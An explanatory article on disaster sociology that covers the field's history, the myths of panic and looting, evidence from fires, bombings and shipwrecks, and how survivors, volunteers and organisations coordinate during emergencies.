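# Disaster Sociology: Why Communities Cooperate in Local Emergencies and Struggle with Global Threats

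## Where disaster research came from and what it studies

Disaster sociology is the study of how people, organisations and communities behave when an earthquake, flood, explosion or similar event disrupts their lives. It became a continuous research field in the United States in the early 1950s. Its best-known finding is that most people in a stricken community stay calm and help each other, nearly the opposite of what films and many officials lead us to expect. The field has had less success with dangers that unfold over months or years and reach many countries at once. People who would rescue a neighbour from a collapsed house may disagree with him about whether such a danger exists.

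On 21 March 1952 a cluster of tornadoes crossed the Mississippi valley, and two of them levelled the town of Judsonia in White County, Arkansas. They destroyed 650 buildings and killed 46 people, according to the history blog Atomic Skies (2014). *Tornadoes*, in the Encyclopedia of Arkansas, gives a toll of more than fifty for Judsonia and Bald Knob together. Sociologists have since visited hundreds of stricken communities, and their reports of the first hours are much alike. Survivors usually begin searching for the injured before the impact is over, and they typically make more than 90 percent of the rescues, according to an estimate in *Human and Group Behavior in the Emergency Period of Disasters* (Quarantelli, 1993). E. L. Quarantelli, who died in 2017, did more than any other sociologist to build the field.

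COVID-19, by contrast, was a danger that the whole world shared and that lasted for years. In *COVID-19 and Disaster Research*, the sociologist Kathleen Tierney describes a great deal of mutual help in the United States: breweries made hand sanitiser, donations poured into food banks, and households joined together to share the load. She also describes widespread and sometimes violent resistance to health guidance, attacks on people of Asian ancestry, and a collapse of trust in the health agencies. She writes that research on earlier disasters had failed to predict many of these patterns. How well findings from places like Judsonia apply to such a danger depends partly on who collected them, for whom, and how.

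### From Halifax to the Disaster Research Center

On 6 December 1917 the French munitions ship Mont Blanc, loaded with TNT, collided with a Belgian relief ship in the harbour of Halifax, Nova Scotia, and blew up. Samuel Prince, a young priest who had earlier helped to deal with the dead of the Titanic, took part in the relief work. He then wrote his doctoral thesis at Columbia University, *Catastrophe and Social Change* (1920), on how the explosion had changed the city. The sociologist Thomas Drabek, an early member of the Disaster Research Center, calls it the first social-scientific study of a disaster. According to Drabek's *Launching the DRC* (2019), it became a model because of the idea that a researcher could draw general statements from one case and test them on the next.

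For thirty years hardly anyone took up the idea. Pitirim Sorokin published a largely speculative book on war, revolution, famine and pestilence in 1942, and the encyclopedia article *Disaster Research* notes that nobody built on either man's work. The US government gathered related evidence through large surveys of German and Japanese cities bombed in the Second World War. The prospect of nuclear war then brought funding. Army planners imagined crowds blocking evacuation routes and looters smashing shop windows, and storms, earthquakes, fires and floods were the nearest thing to a nuclear attack that they could observe at home. According to Atomic Skies, the Army paid the National Opinion Research Center (NORC), a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, $50,000 to send people into disaster zones.

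The NORC project ran from 1950 to 1954 under Charles Fritz, and Quarantelli was one of the graduate students he trained. Its teams went to an earthquake in Bakersfield, California, to air crashes, and to tornadoes in Arkansas, Massachusetts and Texas. Twenty-six researchers reached Judsonia thirteen days after the tornado, while people were still picking through the wreckage. They took tape recorders and notebooks to a representative sample of homes across the county, and were surprised that most occupants agreed to be interviewed.

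Other groups were doing research at the same time. One studied the effects of atomic weapons on troops, and its reports stayed secret for years. Another, at the University of Maryland, looked for ways to prevent panic. In 1952 the National Academy of Sciences set up a Committee on Disaster Studies, which sponsored a wide range of research until the early 1960s. In September 1963 Quarantelli founded the Disaster Research Center (DRC) at Ohio State University with two other sociologists, Russell Dynes and J. Eugene Haas. The DRC moved to the University of Delaware in 1985 and has operated continuously since its founding, which is a large part of why the field lasted.

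### How the field teams worked

The founders of the DRC wanted a team collecting data as soon as a disaster happened. They mostly wanted to know which organisations responded, what each of them did, what went wrong, and how they communicated with one another. They had barely begun to plan when, on 31 October 1963, a propane explosion at the Indianapolis Coliseum killed 81 people and injured about 400. Four of the staff left for Indianapolis the next morning without a finished list of questions, and worked out the main ones on the way. Colleagues returned about a week later for more interviews with emergency responders, and Drabek went back a year later.

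Besides conducting interviews, the team obtained recordings from the Indianapolis police and fire departments, which Drabek used to design an experiment. He brought police dispatchers from Columbus, Ohio, into a laboratory set up like their communications room, gave them several sessions of ordinary calls, and then, without warning, staged the calls that would follow an air crash. The dispatchers fell further and further behind, and began to improvise in how they called up extra help and handled each call. The experiment complemented the field trips because the researchers could watch people under stress instead of asking them about it afterwards.

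*The Effects of a Threatening Rumor on a Disaster-Stricken Community* (1958) describes a study that began with a newspaper story. A technical director of the Committee on Disaster Studies had read about "panic" in the flooded city of Port Jervis, New York, after a false rumour that a dam had broken. Five days after the rumour, three researchers were in the city interviewing officials to find out whether large numbers of people had perceived a threat and acted on it. A larger study was planned only after these interviews.

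The number of cases studied by the Disaster Research Center (DRC) grew quickly. Quarantelli and Dynes (1971), in *Images of Disaster Behavior*, reported nearly 100 field studies, in many American states and in Japan, Chile, Yugoslavia, Italy, Iran, El Salvador and Greece. By 1993 Quarantelli cited over 535, and the center's *DRC Around the World* now lists more than 700. These totals include both brief visits and long investigations, so they indicate the variety of the evidence better than its depth.

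### What counts as a disaster

The early staff began arguing almost at once about what counted as a disaster. A team returning from a major flood in Cincinnati called it a "routine disaster" because the river flooded so regularly that officials had planned for it and stayed ahead of it, with little sense of urgency. The flood had not thrown the city's life into disorder. Sociologists came to define disasters by that disorder rather than by the physical agent, so a false rumour of a burst dam can interest them as much as a real flood.

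Quarantelli defines an emergency as an event, such as a traffic accident or an ordinary house fire, that the usual agencies handle in the usual way. A disaster is a sudden event that disrupts the everyday routines of a whole community, though the community can still get help from unaffected places. Most transport accidents are emergencies, but Quarantelli gives as an exception a train derailment at Mississauga, near Toronto, where a chemical threat forced 215,000 people out of their homes.

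Quarantelli argues that disasters differ from everyday emergencies in kind, not only in size. In a disaster the fire service or hospital must work with many organisations it has never dealt with, and it gives up some control over its own staff and equipment. Its standards must change too. On an ordinary day a good ambulance service is a fast one, but in a disaster the harder question may be which of the many injured people should get the few ambulances there are. The boundary between public and private also blurs, as volunteers and firms take on public work. An agency that plans for a disaster as if it were a very big accident will therefore plan badly. Quarantelli also distinguishes disasters from catastrophes, which devastate most of a region so that neighbouring communities cannot help. Transboundary crises go further still, spreading between countries and sectors.

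Researchers also distinguish crises by what the people involved want. In a consensus crisis, such as a flood, nobody involved wants to make things worse. In a conflict crisis, such as a riot, a terrorist attack or a war, some party wants to worsen or prolong it. Researchers disagree about whether conflict crises count as disasters. According to *Disaster Research*, most exclude them because nobody in a disaster is deliberately trying to cause harm, though researchers generally agree that both belong to a broader category, which the sociologist Allen Barton named "collective stress situations". The evidence for widespread cooperation comes mainly from consensus crises. Some events have features of both kinds of crisis. A pandemic can occur without anyone wanting the virus to spread, but Tierney points out that some people gain power or money when the public cannot agree on the facts.

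### The disaster myths

The first generation of fieldworkers repeatedly found that popular beliefs about disasters did not match what they saw, and they called these beliefs "disaster myths". Quarantelli and Dynes cared about the myths because officials act on them. An official who expects panic will hold back a warning until the last minute. One who expects looting will ask for troops and perhaps martial law, and one who thinks survivors are helpless will send supplies that nobody requested. The five beliefs that recur in the literature are given here with what Quarantelli said the fieldwork had found about each.

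- People in danger will panic. Nearly everyone is afraid, but flight that disregards other people is rare, involves few people and is soon over.
- Survivors will loot and commit other crimes. Stories of looting circulate after almost every disaster, while actual cases are few and crime rates usually fall.
- Survivors will be too stunned to look after themselves. They search, improvise and take each other in, and formal relief organisations are among the last places most of them turn to.
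- Large numbers will break down mentally. Sleeplessness, anxiety and loss of appetite are common and mostly short-lived, but clinic visits and hospital admissions show no rise that points to new severe illness.
- Police, nurses and other key workers will abandon their posts to look after their families. The conflict causes them real strain, but those whose jobs are necessary in the crisis generally do them.

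Quarantelli also wrote that most problems in the emergency period start with the organisations that come to help, which lack information and coordinate poorly, rather than with the victims.

He did not think all five points were equally well supported. In his 2008 paper *Conventional Beliefs and Counterintuitive Realities*, he reviewed the list after half a century of research and found solid support for the points on panic, passivity and the abandonment of duty. Looting was still very rare in typical disasters in Western societies, but it was unclear how common it was elsewhere, and mass looting could occur in catastrophes if other social conditions favoured it. The mental health question was "hotly disputed" between two camps that he thought would be hard to reconcile. In 1993 he had called lasting trauma a myth without much qualification, so this was a considerable retreat, and it seems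 safest to treat the question as open.

### The limits of the method

Much of the evidence consists of what people said afterwards. People in Judsonia had thirteen days to talk over the tornado before they were interviewed, and officials describing their own department's response have reputations to protect. Officials in Indianapolis may have had more at stake. Shortly after the first round of interviews, a grand jury indicted several key officials, including the local fire and police chiefs, and the DRC staff began to wonder whether a court could make them testify about interviews they had promised to keep confidential. Interviewers also hear only from survivors. This matters most for the claim about panic, because the dead cannot report that someone pushed past them or left them behind. Recordings and direct observation help with these problems where they exist. Michaels also warns in *Perishable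 Information, Enduring Insights?* against treating quick-response research as a special method and then excusing it from ordinary standards of rigour.

The evidence is also heavily American. Quarantelli and Dynes wrote that their typical case was a sudden disaster in an American city. Nearly two decades later, Quarantelli (1988), in *Some Legal and Criminal Implications of Research Findings*, still reported that most of the research came from the United States, and mostly from sociologists who studied sudden events. Yet most disasters happen in developing countries. Quarantelli and Dynes defended the findings by saying that the similarities they saw in their work abroad had impressed them more than the differences, and *Disaster Research* lists helpful behaviour among the few universal patterns. This is encouraging, but it rests on far fewer cases.

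The research teams were drawn from a narrow group. In *The Politics of Producing Social Science Disaster Knowledge*, the historian Cécile Stephanie Stehrenberger notes that women were scarce in the field well into the 1990s, partly because of a belief that men coped better with the hardships of fieldwork. She thinks the near-absence of leading Black, Brown and Indigenous scholars before the 1970s helps explain why researchers did not systematically study how racism shapes disasters. A claim that "the community" pulled together is less reliable if researchers had access to only part of it.

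Then there are the funders. Military and civil defence money paid for much of the early work, and it would be easy to suspect that the sponsors got the answers they wanted. The record does not fit that suspicion very well. The planners expected social breakdown, and the researchers told them that they were mostly wrong, adding a good deal of implied criticism of civil defence. (A government preparing its citizens for nuclear war might also have been glad to hear that civilians stay calm, so the direction of any bias is hard to settle.)

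Stehrenberger's more telling point is that military funding influenced which events researchers studied. They looked for disasters that resembled a nuclear attack, with sudden destruction concentrated in one place. Fritz included this concentration in time and space in his 1961 definition of disaster. The preference outlasted the military funding because teams that specialise in rapid response need sudden events to respond to. As a result, the evidence comes mainly from events where everyone nearby could see the damage at the same time.

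There was at least one early exception. In the summer of 1955 polio struck several hundred children in Massachusetts, and some communities delayed opening their schools. In September a team interviewed 326 mothers of school-age children. Few of them fully understood what the health officials had recommended. Only a few of the parents who thought that opening the schools was a real threat got official policy changed. These questions of trust, understanding and influence were much closer to those of 2020 than to anything the interviewers had asked in Judsonia. But an epidemic has no immediate aftermath for a field team to rush to, and Stehrenberger argues that disaster researchers' attachment to rapid fieldwork kept them from engaging with epidemics as slow disasters, even though they knew that was what epidemics were.

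## Panic and helping in the first minutes

Panic is the leading disaster myth, but whether people panic depends a good deal on what the word means. In everyday speech it covers terror, headlong running and foolish decisions. *The Sociology of Panic* (Quarantelli, 2001) traces the oldest sense to the Greek god Pan, who supposedly could cause sudden fear when there was no threat. Disaster sociologists mostly use the word for the way some people treat others while escaping.

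### What counts as panic

Quarantelli defined panic in 1954 as behavior in which people disregard their ordinary social relationships and stop acting as members of their groups (Aguirre, 2025, *Panic Flight in the Social Sciences of Disasters*). The standard example is a parent who abandons young children to save himself. A woman who runs screaming from a shaking building with her child in her arms is terrified, but she is not panicking in this sense. Quarantelli called panic nonsocial rather than antisocial because people in panic don't wish to hurt anyone but have stopped taking others into account. They keep fleeing until they think they are out of danger.

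Quarantelli thought panic required an unusual combination of circumstances. People must see a sudden and direct threat to their lives in a very small space, and believe that they can still get out by their own efforts but that nobody around them can help. Sailors in a sunken submarine and miners behind a rockfall do not panic, because they see no way out. The sociologists Ralph Turner and Lewis Killian stressed competition, arguing that panic is more likely where there are few exits, and where people who know little about the threat believe that the way out is about to close.

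A disaster that strikes a whole town rarely produces this combination. After a tornado, survivors have open ground, neighbours within reach and no exit to compete for. They also have a strong reason to go towards the damage, because their relatives may be under the wreckage. Even heavy bombing seldom caused panic. Clarke (2002), in *Panic*, reports that American researchers who studied the bombed cities of Germany and Japan found little chaos, apart from some uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm. That exception fits Quarantelli's account, since a firestorm can cut off escape routes much as a fire in a building does.

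So the absence of panic in a flooded town is weak evidence about human nature, and a fire in a crowded room is a harder test of whether people panic.

### The Beverly Hills Supper Club

On 28 May 1977, roughly 1,200 people were in the Cabaret Room of the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Southgate, Kentucky, when staff discovered a fire elsewhere in the building. The room had two side exits that led outdoors and a front entrance that led to another part of the club. In Clarke's account, after staff told customers to leave, a handful went to the front entrance, ran into smoke and flames, and came back. The others filed calmly towards the side exits. Then smoke and fire poured into the room, and some people screamed, pushed, or jumped over tables and chairs. The fire killed 165 people, and all the deaths in the Cabaret Room happened near the side exits.

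In *Panic and the Breakdown of Social Order* (1987), the sociologist Norris Johnson used interviews and observations from police records of the fire to test two theories. In the classical theory of panic, fear makes people irrational, and irrational people become selfish. In Johnson's alternative, "unregulated competition", people need not be irrational. They decide that the usual rules of civility no longer apply, so each is free to compete for a way out. He found no support for either theory. Aguirre reports that Johnson and his colleague William Feinberg found that people pushed and yelled where locked doors forced part of the crowd to turn back against the rest, but that most remained orderly even then, and that helping was more common than aggression. Some people went back into the burning building to look for relatives.

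A grand jury, by contrast, blamed the victims' "panic" in August 1978, according to a newspaper chronology in US Deadly Events' *1977 — May 28, Beverly Hills Supper Club Fire, Southgate, Kentucky*. But the jury also noted that people in the Cabaret Room stayed in their seats after the warning until conditions in the room showed them they had to leave, which is hard to reconcile with panic. Clarke thinks more people would have survived if they had felt urgency sooner, and he blames a building that was inadequate for emergencies.

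Johnson's evidence comes from survivors, a weakness it shares with most evidence in this field. The survivors were also talking to the police, so anyone who had shoved their way to the door had good reason not to mention it. Researchers still use this evidence. Young (2024), in *Where the Smoke Was Coming From*, converted the statements and the police evacuation maps into a computer-readable dataset to test whether rules of behaviour drawn from another nightclub fire also fit this one.

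Johnson's other two cases suggest that the conditions for panic are not always enough to cause it. In 1985 depositors rushed to withdraw their savings from the Home State Savings Bank in Cincinnati, where anyone at the back of the queue could expect to lose money. In December 1979 about 8,000 people were waiting outside a Cincinnati arena for a concert by The Who, and 11 died in the crush. Newspapers blamed panic, but according to Clarke, about 25 people fell after the doors opened, and those next to them formed a human cordon to protect them. People further back could not see what was happening and kept pressing forward, and the cordon gave way. The crowd was not fleeing anything; overcrowding and a lack of information were enough to cause the deaths.

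Clarke adds a case in which people were fleeing for their lives. On 1 June 1999 an American Airlines jet slid off the runway at Little Rock, Arkansas, broke open and caught fire, killing 11 of the 145 people on board. One survivor told investigators that "panic set in", but then described how he and several other men had pulled at a hole in the fuselage to widen it, and how he had let a flight attendant and six to eight others out before he left. Other survivors remembered a single-file line in the smoke-filled cabin. Some of these people may have been panicking in the dictionary sense, but hardly any were by Quarantelli's definition.

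### New York and London

The attack on the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001 sent thousands of people into the stairwells at once. A construction worker on the 34th floor of the North Tower told reporters that "it was a mass panic", but most other accounts contradict this. Aguirre cites Rory Connell's detailed analysis of first-person stories that survivors gave to newspapers. In these stories, people on the stairs quickly settled on their own rules. They walked in single file, did not talk or cut in, and passed information and supplies up and down the line. Clarke writes that almost everyone below the floors the aircraft hit got out alive, largely because of how people behaved. Newspapers choose which stories to print, so Connell's sample cannot show how common this behavior was. The survival of nearly everyone below the impact is better evidence that the evacuation was orderly, because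 a jammed staircase would have killed people.

Colleagues in an office tower may help each other largely because they know each other, but most passengers on a rush-hour train are strangers. On 7 July 2005, bombs on three London Underground trains and a bus killed 52 people besides the bombers. The psychologists John Drury, Chris Cocking and Stephen Reicher collected accounts from 90 survivors and 56 witnesses. According to Aguirre, these people described a feeling of unity with those around them, which came from going through the bombing together. They helped each other partly because of this feeling, and some took risks to help strangers. They believed they were still in danger, so relief that the worst was over cannot explain the helping.

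### Why people help

One explanation is that people bring their relationships and roles into the emergency with them. Clarke writes that people die as they live, "with friends, loved ones and colleagues". The psychologist Jonathan Sime studied a 1973 fire at the Summerland leisure centre on the Isle of Man and found that people's choice of exit depended strongly on where their companions were. Mawson (2005), in *Understanding mass panic and other collective responses to threat and disaster*, builds a general theory on such findings. He argues that frightened people mainly seek out familiar people and places, and that separation from those they love distresses them more than physical danger does. Many people in a crowd that appears to be fleeing may therefore be trying to reach someone.

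Jobs have a similar effect. Aguirre writes that restaurant staff in several fires took great risks for their customers. Young suggests that waiters and other employees felt responsible for patrons in a way they would not have for a stranger in the street.

These loyalties can be deadly. On 20 February 2003 a fire at the Station nightclub in West Warwick, Rhode Island, filled the building with toxic smoke in under a minute and killed 100 of the 465 people inside. Aguirre and his colleagues reconstructed who had come with whom. Most of the women were waiting for the show near the stage, furthest from the usable exits, while the men in their groups were at the bar on the other side of the room. When the fire started, they went to find each other and passed exits that could have saved them. People who had come alone took some of the shortest routes out and had the lowest death rate, while groups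 of four or more had the highest. The correlation between the size of a group and its members' chances of dying was 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Feinberg and Johnson had found a correlation of 0.79 in the Beverly Hills Supper Club fire. Researchers disagree about the reason, but the most likely one is that larger groups spend longer looking for their members and reach the exits last.

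Young had earlier built a computer model of the Station fire in which simulated people look for their companions before leaving. It reproduced most of the behaviour seen that night. A model can fit for the wrong reasons, but this one shows that blind terror is not needed to explain the outcome.

Existing ties explain very little of what happened on the London trains, however. In *Everyone for themselves* (2009), Drury, Cocking and Reicher offer a second explanation, the social identity model, which they contrast with both the "mass panic" theory and the theory of existing bonds. In this model, people can think of themselves as individuals or as members of a group, and they switch between the two as circumstances change. Passengers in a carriage normally think of themselves as individuals who happen to be going the same way. A bomb puts them all in the same danger, which gives them a reason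 to see the whole carriage as "us". People care more about members of their own group, so the passengers help strangers for much the same reason that they would help friends.

The two explanations are compatible but make different predictions. If social ties alone explained helping, people would mainly help their companions, and those who had come alone would compete with one another. If shared identity also matters, strangers should help each other most when they can see that they are all in danger. The evidence from London supports that prediction. But the survivors' sense of unity may have come partly from the helping, since people naturally feel close to a stranger who has just pulled them out of the wreckage. Accounts gathered after the event cannot establish which came first.

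### Shipwrecks

Studies of shipwrecks avoid the problem of hearing only from survivors, because passenger lists record the dead as well as the living. These studies also give a much less comforting picture of how people behave.

The economists Bruno Frey, David Savage and Benno Torgler compared the sinkings of two similar liners with similar passengers in *Interaction of natural survival instincts and internalized social norms exploring the Titanic and Lusitania disasters* (2010). The Titanic took two hours and forty minutes to sink in April 1912, and women, children and first-class passengers had a better chance of surviving. The Lusitania sank in 18 minutes after a German submarine torpedoed it in May 1915, and people in their physical prime were more likely to survive. Frey and his colleagues suggest that time made the difference, because people's first impulse is to save themselves and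 social norms take time to influence behavior again.

Mikael Elinder and Oscar Erixson, also economists, later studied a much larger sample. *Gender, social norms, and survival in maritime disasters* (2012) covers 18 shipwrecks over three centuries, with more than 15,000 people on board. Women were less likely to survive than men, which made the Titanic unusual, and crew members were considerably more likely to survive than passengers. Elinder and Erixson found no sign that norms had more effect on ships that sank slowly, which counts against the idea that norms need time to take hold. The captain did matter, because he could choose to enforce "women and children first". They concluded that "every man for himself" described behaviour at sea better than chivalry did.

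These survival rates are the strongest evidence against the picture of general helpfulness, but they do not show how people behaved. Men may have survived more often because they could swim, wore lighter clothes or had the strength to hold on to wreckage. Crew members knew the ship and were often on deck already. The Lusitania listed so badly that the crew could not launch many of its lifeboats, which would have favoured the young and fit even if everyone had tried to help others. In the Station fire, most of the women were standing in the worst part of the room, so a comparison of death rates by sex would partly reflect where people stood.

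Even with these allowances, it ought to matter that people on a sinking ship may have to compete for lifeboat seats, whereas letting someone go ahead on a wide staircase in a burning office causes a delay of only a second or two. Most of the evidence for cooperation comes from situations in which helping required little sacrifice or people's interests did not conflict, and the shipwrecks suggest that cooperation is less reliable when interests do conflict. A person can take the last seat calmly, so the shipwreck studies are a bigger problem for the claim that people help than for the claim that they rarely panic.

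### Is panic rare only by definition?

Sociologists find panic rare partly because they define it narrowly. If panic meant "disorder caused by fear", it would turn up in nearly every serious crowd disaster, and some engineers use the word in roughly that way. Aguirre searched a database for papers on computer simulations of building evacuations and found that 401 of 1,580 mentioned panic. He himself defines panic as a crowd's attempt to work out new norms under threat and time pressure, so he sees it as mostly social and rational. Quarantelli and Aguirre could agree on every fact about a fire and still disagree about whether people had panicked. Quarantelli eventually told Clarke that he no longer thought the term belonged in social science.

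It is better to drop the word "panic" and ask about the separate claims behind it. Drury, Novelli and Stott, in *Psychological disaster myths in the perception and management of mass emergencies* (2013), list several: that crowds exaggerate danger, that emotion overwhelms reason, that fear is contagious, and that each person cares only about their own survival. Their survey of 448 people in the United Kingdom shows why the separation is useful. Police officers and civilian safety professionals were neutral on whether crowds panic, but both groups agreed that emotion overcomes rational thought in an emergency crowd.

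The evidence mostly contradicts the claim that people exaggerate danger. The usual mistake in fires is to underestimate it, as people did at the Beverly Hills Supper Club when they stayed in their seats. Reports of mass panic also tend to prove exaggerated when somebody checks them. A Swedish radio station once broadcast a fictitious news programme about an accident at a nuclear plant, and within an hour other media were reporting widespread panic. When Karl Erik Rosengren and his colleagues surveyed the audience, they found that fewer than 10 percent had believed the programme, fewer than 1 percent had done anything about it, and nobody had fled.

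Whether flight spreads through a crowd by contagion is harder to judge. In an experiment by the transport researchers Milad Haghani and Majid Sarvi, people leaving a room tended to avoid the exits that most others were using, and a greater sense of urgency did not change this. This contradicts the assumption, common in computer models, that frightened people copy the majority, but volunteers in an experiment know that they are safe. In false alarms about gunmen or bombs, many people run because they see others running, which seems reasonable because people who cannot see the threat have little other information.

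The Station fire provides rare evidence about selfishness that does not depend on survivors' memories. The state's chief medical officer told Aguirre that the bodies did not show the injuries one would expect if people had fought each other to get out. Survivors told Aguirre's team that they had not panicked but that the people around them had. They cannot all have been right, and the probable explanation is that each person knew why they were hurrying but could not see the reasons other people had.

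Video may eventually help with this, because it records what people do before they have time to explain it. Aguirre and a Mexican colleague, Jesús Manuel Medrano, have begun to analyse hundreds of YouTube videos of the earthquake that hit Mexico City on 19 September 2017. People ran from buildings they had good reason to think would fall. The videos show no violence, and only three or four of the hundreds of people visible were screaming or crying uncontrollably. Some appealed for calm, or got children out of a school bus damaged by falling debris. The analysis is incomplete, and the sample depends on what people chose to film and upload. The videos also show open streets, where Quarantelli's conditions predict little panic.

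The figure that researchers quote most often comes from Quarantelli, who told Clarke that in nearly 700 field studies he would be hard pressed to cite more than "a very few marginal instances" of panic. Most of those studies were of events that struck whole communities, so they are weak evidence of how often people panic in a sealed room. Clarke also concedes that nobody has done the full survey of disasters needed to support a statistical claim.

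The researcher D. D. Smith was in such a room on 17 July 1974, when a bomb exploded in the Tower of London. He watched what people did and interviewed survivors afterwards. By his account, 20 of the 80 people there panicked and another 20 acted in a confused way. He saw panic in six of the 21 families and groups of friends, and an exchange between two of the groups seems to have helped set it off. Some groups stopped their own members from dashing for the door. A quarter is far from "extremely rare", even if Smith's standard for panic was looser than Quarantelli's. This is a single case, and the confined cases from Kentucky, Rhode Island and Arkansas point the other way, but it is the only one of them in which a social scientist was present when the danger began.

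## How rescuers and volunteers organise themselves

Survivors make most of the rescues after a tornado or an earthquake, and they have usually seen only their own street. Quarantelli writes that they tend to assume it is the centre of the damage and underestimate how far the destruction extends. Their next actions depend on where they are and whom they feel responsible for. Some dig for neighbours or drive the injured to hospital. Others try to find out whether relatives across town are safe, or set off for work because they think their colleagues will need them. A few start clearing debris from the road or directing traffic without waiting for instructions. Officials who arrive later often see only confusion, although nearly everyone there is trying to do something specific.

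Searchers do best when they know whom to look for. Dynes (2006), in *Social Capital*, reports that after the Italian earthquake of 1980, 97 percent of the trapped and injured people who reached medical care had been rescued with bare hands and shovels rather than heavy equipment. Rescuers reached 46 percent of the trapped people who lived alone and 61 percent of those who lived with others. People who lived alone also died at 2.4 times the rate of people who had family with them. Some of this difference may be due to age or housing, since people who live alone are often old. But a study of a gasoline explosion in Guadalajara, Mexico, which Dynes quotes, found that a buried person's chances depended on whether the searchers included somebody who cared about them and knew where they had probably been at the time.

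In the Station nightclub fire, people died looking for companions because they had hardly a minute to get out. But a person trapped under rubble may survive for hours, and a companion who comes looking is often their best chance of rescue.

### How strangers agree on what to do

A search party of strangers has no appointed leader and no set rules. Ralph Turner and Lewis Killian's emergent norm theory explains how such people come to act together. Turner and Killian thought that crowds follow rules, as other groups do, but that the rules are new. Christiansen (2019), in *Emergent-Norm Theory*, quotes their description of "a norm that arises in a special situation". Some earlier theorists had thought that a crowd's excitement infected otherwise sensible people, and others that crowds attracted people who already wanted to misbehave.

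The process begins when something happens that people's usual rules don't cover. They look at one another, ask what is going on and compare guesses, which researchers call milling. In *Milling and Public Warnings*, Wood, Mileti and colleagues looked for ways to word phone alerts to reduce the time people spend milling. Then somebody says or does something that suggests a way of seeing the situation. Turner and Killian called this person a keynoter. At a collapsed house, it might be a woman who starts passing bricks back to the people behind her. If others join in, passing bricks becomes the right thing to do there, and people will soon rebuke anyone who stands in the way with a camera.

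The people in the line may have different feelings and motives. One may be looking for his brother, while another stays because leaving would be embarrassing. Turner and Killian expected such differences even in a crowd that seems to act as one. They also doubted that anonymity explains how people behave in crowds, because a rule has little force unless people can tell who is breaking it.

The office workers who walked down the World Trade Center stairs in single file on 11 September 2001 were following a rule of this kind. Rules about property can change just as quickly. Dynes quotes an account of American disasters in which people may break into a warehouse to get generators for a hospital without the police or the public regarding it as burglary. Taking goods purely for oneself meets strong disapproval. Lumen Learning's *Flash Mobs* applies the theory to survivors of Hurricane Katrina,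 whose search for supplies looked like looting to outsiders.

An emergent norm is easy to find after the event, whatever people did, so the theory needs predictions that could fail. Vigo, Aguirre and Wenger (1998) tested some with a survey of 415 people who worked at the World Trade Center when a bomb exploded there in February 1993. As the theory predicted, the size of people's groups and their existing relationships both affected when they left. The researchers also found interactions they had not expected. Critics object that Turner and Killian paid too little attention to the relationships and differences in power that people bring with them. This objection seems fair for the first hour, since people don't need a new norm to start digging for their own children. The theory is more useful for questions that habit does not settle, such as whether it is all right to take a stranger's truck.

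### Who comes to a disaster

While the survivors are still digging, outsiders begin to arrive. In 1957 Charles Fritz, who had led the NORC field teams, and J. H. Mathewson gave this the name convergence, meaning the movement of people, goods and information towards a disaster site. They divided the people who come into five groups:

- returnees, who left the area and want to go home;
- the anxious, who are looking for relatives and friends;
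- helpers;
- the curious;
- exploiters, who hope to profit.

In *Rebel Food…Renegade Supplies* (2002), James Kendra and Tricia Wachtendorf of the Disaster Research Center identified all five groups in New York after the attack of 11 September 2001. They drew on more than 750 hours of observation at command posts, warehouses and rest centres. The exploiters included vendors who falsely claimed that part of the price of their souvenirs would go to the victims. Kendra and Wachtendorf also saw people who fitted none of the five groups, such as the crowds who stood beside the West Side Highway with flags and cheered the emergency vehicles. Their *Reconsidering Convergence and Converger Legitimacy* (2003) added people who came to mourn. The distinctions matter at the cordon, because a barrier that stops souvenir sellers also stops people looking for missing relatives.

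Disasters can draw very large numbers of volunteers. In a survey of Mexico City residents, about 10 percent said they had volunteered immediately after the 1985 earthquake, which Dynes translates into more than two million people. Nearly half of the volunteers said they had worked for four days or longer. They came from all over the city, including undamaged districts, and only 5.5 percent of the whole sample had suffered considerable damage to their homes. Respondents may have exaggerated their help, but even one million volunteers would far outnumber the staff of any rescue service.

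### Four kinds of organisation

Disasters also create work that is in nobody's job description. Rescuers need meals, and someone has to clear private land or carry messages when the telephones fail. *Expertise in the Wired Wild West* (2015) describes how volunteers dealt with livestock during floods in Colorado. The staff of the Disaster Research Center wanted to know who does such work, so they sorted the organisations they saw by whether their tasks were usual or new, and whether their members worked together in the usual way or in a new structure.

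| | Usual tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **Existing structure** | *Established*: a police department directing traffic | *Extending*: a construction company clearing debris |
| **New structure** | *Expanding*: a Red Cross chapter that takes on many volunteers to run shelters | *Emergent*: a crew of strangers that forms to clear up after a tornado |

Until a disaster happens, part of an expanding organisation exists only in its plans, which set out what the extra people will do and whom they will answer to. In an extending organisation the whole group volunteers together, so a scout troop can carry messages for an emergency centre under its usual scoutmaster. Dynes stresses that both kinds of volunteer arrive through existing relationships, although journalists often describe them as individuals acting on impulse.

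Emergent groups are the only ones that did not exist before the disaster. The sociologist Louis Zurcher described a work crew that formed after a tornado. Its members divided the work among themselves and developed strong solidarity, and the crew broke up before anyone tried to make it permanent. Dynes thinks authority in such groups depends on ability rather than rank. In New York, some bicycle couriers formed an emergent group after officials turned them away as volunteers. They rode around the edge of the closed zone with coffee, sandwiches and fruit for police at the checkpoints, people waiting to get in, and homeless people.

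All these organisations get in each other's way at first. Some send too many people, or send them to the most visible damage instead of the most serious. Others find volunteers already doing what they consider their job. Ambulances cannot move until somebody has cleared the road. Each of these problems makes one organisation find out what another is doing, and Dynes writes that coordination is often a by-product of this search for information. The organisations gradually come to rely on one place for that information, usually in the local government. They agree more easily because nearly everyone already puts the injured first. Police, fire and hospital staff mostly keep their normal duties, but with fewer formalities until the emergency begins to end. For example, a payment that used to need two signatures may need only one.

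Dynes limits this account to developed societies, chiefly the United States. Readers could also disagree about how to classify the groups in his examples, since a crew of apparent strangers may belong to the same church.

### The boat evacuation of Manhattan

On the morning of 11 September 2001, many people fleeing the World Trade Center ran south until they reached the water's edge. Boats took hundreds of thousands of them off the island that day. Kendra and Wachtendorf reached New York on 13 September and stayed for two months, according to the University of Delaware's *On 9/11, America's Dunkirk*. For their book *American Dunkirk*, they interviewed 100 people who had taken part in the evacuation, including captains, crew, waterfront workers, harbour pilots and Coast Guard officials.

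Ferries that had been bringing commuters in began taking people out almost at once. In Professional Mariner's *A shining light in our darkest hour*, Imperatore of NY Waterway, the largest private ferry operator in the port, recalls that there was no central authority yet, "so we just went ahead and did it". When the Coast Guard called for "all available boats" at 10:45 a.m., boats had already been at work for close to two hours, according to the journalist Kieran Mulvaney. Some captains told Kendra and Wachtendorf that they did not hear about the call until much later.

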